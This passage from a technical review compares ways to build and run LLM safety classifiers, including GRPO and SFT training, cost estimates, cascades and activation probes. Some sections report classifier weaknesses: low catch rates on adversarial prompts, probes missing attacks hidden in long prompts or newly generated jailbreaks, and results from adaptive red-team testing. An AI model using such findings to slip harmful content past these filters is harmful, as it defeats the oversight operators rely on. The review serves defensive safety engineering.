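Alibaba tested it on new rules for an online shop and on changes to the scope of existing categories. YuFeng-XGuard gave its verdict without reasoning first. The F1 scores were:

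| Model | New category | Changed scope |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 |

SFT greatly improved YuFeng-XGuard's fast verdicts, and the model also beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 0.77 and 0.67 on the two tests. But a general-purpose Qwen3-32B beat YuFeng-XGuard on both tests when prompted and allowed to reason, and even the 8-billion-parameter version roughly matched it. A GRPO classifier that reasons should therefore be judged by whether it beats its own base model when that model is given the same rules and allowed to reason.

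Changes of scope were difficult for every model. YuFeng-XGuard's precision was 0.65 and Qwen3-32B's was 0.64, so about a third of their flags were wrong.

Training a classifier on more written rules may help only with similar rules. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding examples with written rules from one benchmark to a small guard model's training data raised its score on that benchmark's test set from 64.8 to 70.3, but barely improved its scores on two other benchmarks.

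### Other languages

GRPO's largest gain in Alibaba's comparison was on multilingual prompts, but Alibaba's full training set covers 25 languages, so the result is weak evidence about languages a classifier has not been trained on. *MrGuard* (2025) also trains on several languages. It starts with SFT on multilingual examples, then adds harder language variants in the second and third rounds of GRPO.

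Evidence from outside safety is more encouraging. *AdaMame* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, found that models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT models beyond their training settings. It also found that rewarding only correct answers tends to push the reasoning into whichever language gives the best accuracy, usually English. For a safety classifier, this could improve the verdict but leave the rationale in a language that local reviewers or users cannot read.

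The reasoning can also mix languages. When Li and colleagues applied RSafe's training method to Qwen3-8B, 25 percent of the outputs mixed English and Chinese. GSPR's cold start and format reward reduced this to 0.04 percent.

### Overlap between training and test data

Some results overstate transfer because the training and test examples come from the same sources. RSafe's training data comes from the training splits of four of its six main test sets. Examples from one source tend to share a style, a set of rules and labelling mistakes, even if no item appears twice.

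Alibaba drew YuFeng-XGuard's training data from many public benchmarks, and S-Eval was a key source. Alibaba also based the classifier's categories on S-Eval and used S-Eval as a test. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on S-Eval was 92.5, more than five points ahead of any other developer's classifier, but on OpenAI Moderation it scored 72.3 against 81.1 for the best rival. Its lead on S-Eval may be partly because it learned that benchmark's rules in training.

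The base models may also have been trained on test questions. Li and colleagues left commercial models out of their comparison on new datasets because they could not verify what data those models were trained on. The same doubt applies to the Qwen models they used, since all four datasets were public before Qwen3 came out. Any overlap would affect comparisons with other developers' classifiers more than comparisons between SFT and GRPO runs that start from the same weights and use the same examples, because both runs would benefit from it.

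### Unfamiliar attacks

Testing on a fixed set of attacks can show whether a classifier catches those attacks and whether a change in training has made it worse. F1 alone does not show how many harmful prompts the classifier misses. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, RSafe had an F1 of 0.668, against 0.609 for Llama Guard 3, but its scores imply that it caught only about 52 percent of the harmful ones, compared with about 77 percent of the ordinary harmful prompts.

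A high catch rate on a fixed benchmark does not establish robustness, because a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. Suppose a classifier catches 98 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed sooner. A fixed benchmark also contains only attacks that existed when it was compiled, and developers may since have trained on similar ones.

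To test a classifier against adaptive attackers, testers give skilled people repeated access to it and record how much effort they need to get past it. Martin and Roger cite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, specialised fine-tuned models that underwent thousands of hours of such testing. The studies of RSafe, GSPR and SafeGuard-VL report no comparable test, and Alibaba tested its GRPO model only on fixed sets of attacks. Alibaba acknowledges that YuFeng-XGuard may be vulnerable to new or adaptive attacks and calls for continuous testing.

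## What does the method cost, and when is it worth using?

A developer trains each version of a classifier once but pays to run it on every message. For a busy service, running costs soon exceed training costs, because a reasoning classifier writes hundreds of tokens per message, while one that doesn't reason writes only a few. Several recent systems are designed to reason less without losing accuracy, or to reason about only a small share of messages.

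### Training: rollouts, batches and labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per example on two of Meta's moderation tasks. Their results table doesn't name the measure, but it is probably R@P90:

| Rollouts per example | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Second task | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On the first task, a team that stopped at 16 rollouts would have seen almost no benefit from doubling the number. On the second task, using more than 32 rollouts helped little. The drop at 128 on the first task may be noise, since the scores have no confidence intervals. Larger groups of rollouts mainly help with examples the model rarely gets right.

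Batch size mattered as much. R@P90 on the first task rose sharply when the batch size increased from 128 to 1,024. A large batch can run on a few machines if the program adds up gradients over several passes before it updates the weights. Eight GPUs that each handle four samples per pass reach 1,024 in 32 passes. Liu, Lu and colleagues don't say whether all the runs made the same number of updates. If they did, the larger batch also used eight times the compute, which could explain part of the gain.

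In the study, performance rose sharply at a budget of 2.4 billion training tokens and levelled off from 4.8 billion. The faster of two training libraries processed 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU, so training on 2.4 billion tokens would take about 145 GPU-hours, or roughly $435 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The slower library would need 360 GPU-hours.

This leaves out the judge model that scores rationales. One pass over 661 examples with 64 rollouts each produces 42,304 rationales to grade.

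Even so, compute is probably the smaller expense. Twenty runs to search for good settings would cost less than $10,000 under these assumptions, while Meta takes months to collect expert labels. A method that uses more compute but needs fewer labels is therefore worth using if those labels are reliable.

### Running costs: a worked estimate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed a range of guard models on batches of eight inputs. Two of them, each with 8 billion parameters, give a useful comparison. The last two rows below apply their times to a service with 10 million messages a day:

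| | Llama Guard 3, no rationale | GuardReasoner, rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per message | 3 | 285 |
| Time per message | 29 ms | 792 ms |
| GPU-hours per day | 81 | 2,200 |
| GPUs in constant use | 3.4 | 92 |

The estimate assumes the time per message is the batch time divided by eight. If it is the time for the whole batch, both GPU counts fall by a factor of eight, but the reasoning classifier still needs 27 times as many GPUs. This ratio is smaller than the token ratio because both models have to process the message, which is fast compared with generating tokens one at a time.

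At this volume, the reasoning classifier would use 145 GPU-hours, the estimate for a training run, in under two hours. At 10,000 messages a day, it would take about two months to use that much. Averaging scores over four rationales would nearly quadruple the compute needed to run the classifier.

GuardReasoner had an F1 of 81.0 on prompts, against 68.8 for Llama Guard 3, but this gap overstates the benefit of reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which writes no rationale and takes 64 ms, did about as well as GuardReasoner. Its average F1 over three tasks was 84.5 under the more lenient of its two settings and 82.8 under the stricter one, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner.

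Reasoning can make a classifier too slow to use even when the operator could afford the GPUs. If the times above are shares of a batch's total time, a user waits for the whole batch, which takes about 0.2 seconds with Llama Guard 3 and 6 seconds with GuardReasoner. Artificial Analysis notes that an input check can run alongside the main model, which hides some of the delay, but an output check may have to hold back the reply until it finishes.

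*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks both the input and the output of a customer-service agent, and the user has to wait for both checks. To limit the delay, the team chose a lightweight model over a medium-sized or large reasoning model and gave it lists of what each agent should and should not handle. Accuracy was 95.9 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for a generic guardrail, so more specific rules can greatly improve accuracy without long rationales.

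### AdaGuard: learning when to reason

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at Capital One that takes a message and a list of rules, labels each rule as easy or hard to apply to that message, and writes a rationale only for the hard ones. The difficulty labels used in training come from how often three other models agree on the verdict.

After SFT, Kazemi Rad and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the verdict, and 0, 3, 0 and 3 for format:

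| Rollout | Ordinary GRPO advantage | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, bad format | −0.63 | 0 |
| Right verdict, good format | +1.26 | +2 |
| Wrong verdict, bad format | −1.26 | −2 |
| Wrong verdict, good format | +0.63 | 0 |

Ordinary GRPO adds the format and verdict rewards before normalising them, so the format reward dominates because its scale is larger, and the classifier becomes more likely to give a wrong verdict in good format. Normalising each reward separately gives them equal influence, and a final step rescales the combined advantages over the whole batch. Equal influence may still be too much for format, so a developer might want to give the verdict more weight.

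The reward also measures whether reasoning was useful. Whenever the model reasons about a rule, the program samples a second answer without reasoning and compares the two verdicts:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | +1.5 |
| right | right | +1.0 if the rule was hard, +0.8 if easy |
| wrong | wrong | −0.75 |
| wrong | right | −1.25 |

When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed this comparison, the model soon reasoned about every rule, because the rest of the reward always counted calling a rule hard and then reasoning about it as a good decision. The comparison increases the compute needed for training, since it requires an extra answer for each rule the model reasons about. Training also uses a 120-billion-parameter judge to grade the rationales.

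The results for a small Gemma model, averaged over safety benchmarks and a set of unfamiliar rules, were:

| Mode | F1 | Tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 89.3 | 116 | 2.6 s |
| Always reason | 89.7 | 1,069 | 11.6 s |
| Decide for each rule | 90.3 | 669 | 7.5 s |

A classifier that decides when to reason used 37 percent fewer tokens and took 35 percent less time than one that always reasons, and its F1 was slightly higher. Compared with a classifier that never reasons, its F1 was one point higher but it took almost three times as long, a delay many operators would not accept for that gain.

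Reasoning helped mainly with hard rules, where it raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points before GRPO. Near the end of GRPO training, it corrected about 23 percent of the verdicts it was used for but changed about 17 percent from right to wrong.

### GuardReasoner-Omni: rewarding short correct answers

*GuardReasoner-Omni* takes a simpler approach, in which the classifier always reasons but loses some reward for a long rationale if every verdict is right:

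R = format × (accuracy − penalty)

penalty = β × tanh((L − L_target) / L_target) if accuracy is 1 and L is above L_target, otherwise 0

Here L is the output length in tokens, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty never exceeds β. With a target of 200 tokens and β of 0.2, a correct 300-token output would receive a reward of 0.91. An output with one of its two verdicts wrong receives 0.5 at any length, so the reward does not encourage shorter reasoning on cases the model gets wrong.

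The average results were:

| Model and training | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 85.3 | 71.5 | 278 |
| 3B, GRPO without the penalty | 86.2 | 71.4 | 281 |
| 3B, GRPO with the penalty | 86.2 | 72.8 | 177 |
| 7B, SFT | 85.4 | 71.8 | 280 |
| 7B, GRPO without the penalty | 86.1 | 73.1 | 280 |
| 7B, GRPO with the penalty | 86.4 | 72.9 | 177 |

The length penalty shortened the output by 37 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO alone did not shorten it. Under standard-deviation scaling, a smaller β would hardly weaken the penalty in groups whose verdicts are all correct, so a developer who wants detailed rationales for appeals should choose the target length carefully.

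A similar cut would reduce the worked estimate from 92 GPUs to about 60, which is still about 18 times as many as the one-token classifier needs.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Newer systems save far more time by keeping the reasoning in the model's internal activations. Liu, Li and colleagues started from GuardReasoner and gradually replaced its written rationale with a few hidden states, which the model feeds back as input. The 8-billion-parameter version took 57 ms per message instead of 792, and its average F1 rose from 84.0 to 84.9. Further training on written rationales gave 83.6, and training on labels alone gave 83.0, so the gain did not come only from extra training.

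*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a classifier that avoids even the feedback loop. It reads the message followed by 32 learned tokens, all in one pass. The tokens represent the case that the message is safe, the case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. Using a single pass made the classifier 19 times as fast as its reasoning teacher on single messages and 11 times as fast in batches of 50. On data like its training set, its F1 was higher than the teacher's on two datasets and slightly lower on a third.

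Both systems can write an explanation on request, but they do so after giving the verdict, and the explanation may not describe what led to it. A language model judged 88 percent of the explanations for Liu, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter classifier acceptable. It also accepted 84 percent of those from a version that never saw the classifier's hidden states, so most of the explanations' quality comes from rereading the message.

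These methods may keep GRPO's gains at lower cost. Liu, Li and colleagues also converted GuardReasoner-VL, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, and its F1 rose by about one point on each of three tests. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single model with 3 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight reasoning classifiers, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy along with the content to classify, and can revise the policy without retraining the model. The models use an approach from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI doesn't say whether the algorithm was GRPO.

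OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. Changing the rules for Safety Reasoner takes less time than retraining a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This agrees with Meta's finding that GRPO adds less as SFT data grows. OpenAI recommends its reasoning models when harms change quickly, the rules are subtle, labels are scarce, or decision quality matters more than speed.

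More reasoning isn't always better. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues raised the 20-billion-parameter model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its F1 fell from 90.5 to 82.0, while the token count rose from 199 to 1,600 and the delay from 8 seconds to 63.

### A fast classifier in front of a slow one

OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner selectively. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it first uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant content. It also runs some checks in the background, so the user doesn't wait but OpenAI can still step in if it finds a violation.

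Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost of such an arrangement as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If Llama Guard 3 passed 5 percent of messages to GuardReasoner, the average would be 29 + 0.05 × 792 = 69 ms, and the service in the worked estimate would need about 8 GPUs instead of 92.

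The first stage limits the system's recall. If it catches 98 percent of violations and the second stage confirms 90 percent of those, the system catches 88 percent. But filtering also raises the share of violations from, for example, 1 percent of all traffic to about 20 percent of the messages that reach the second stage. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the second stage's precision would then be 92 percent, compared with 31 percent on unfiltered traffic. Its actual precision would be lower because the harmless messages that reach it are the harder ones to classify. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of them, precision would be 69 percent.

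### Probes on the main model's activations

The first stage can add almost no computation if it reuses what the main model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies the main model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the main model's compute to run.

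Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, their probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system averaged the two scores. This took about a fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier classifier on every exchange. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests, compared with 0.04 percent for the earlier classifier. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that such a cascade adds roughly 1 percent to compute.

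This system has also undergone adaptive testing, which most GRPO classifiers have not. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no attack that worked on all eight target questions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a redesigned one missed 3 percent. The redesigned probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed 42 percent of newly generated ones, compared with 21 percent for Gemini. Using the probe for most cases and Gemini for the 8 percent where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

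A probe works only if the operator runs the main model and can read its activations. It also has to be retrained for each new main model, and it cannot take a written policy as input.

### Choosing a classifier

The main options differ on five conditions:

| | Probe | One-token classifier with SFT | Reasoning classifier with GRPO | Reasoning model with the written policy in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
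| Labels for training | tens of thousands, possibly synthetic | thousands or more | a few hundred good ones | none |
| New rules | new training data | retraining, unless training varied the rules | may follow them, but needs testing | edit the text |
| Added delay | almost none | a fraction of a second | often seconds | often seconds |
| Explanation | none | after the verdict, if at all | before the verdict | before the verdict |
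| Graded scores | yes | yes | mostly near 0 or 1 | mostly near 0 or 1 |

A team with a few hundred expert labels should first use them to test a general reasoning model with the written policy in its prompt. If that model is accurate enough, the team can skip training, which is especially useful if the rules change every few weeks. GRPO is worth trying when the prompted model is not accurate enough, the rules will stay stable for months, and the operator can accept the delay.

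With tens of thousands of reliable labels, SFT on a one-token classifier is the better starting point. The classifier runs faster, and its graded scores let the operator adjust the threshold as needs change. GRPO might still add about a point of F1 if the classifier reasons before giving its verdict, but Alibaba decided the gain was not worth the delay for YuFeng-XGuard.

For a large service, a GRPO-trained classifier fits best in the second stage of a cascade, where it sees a few percent of the traffic and its rationales can help human reviewers. The team should train and test it on messages the first stage flagged, because a classifier that does well on ordinary traffic may do much worse on these harder cases.
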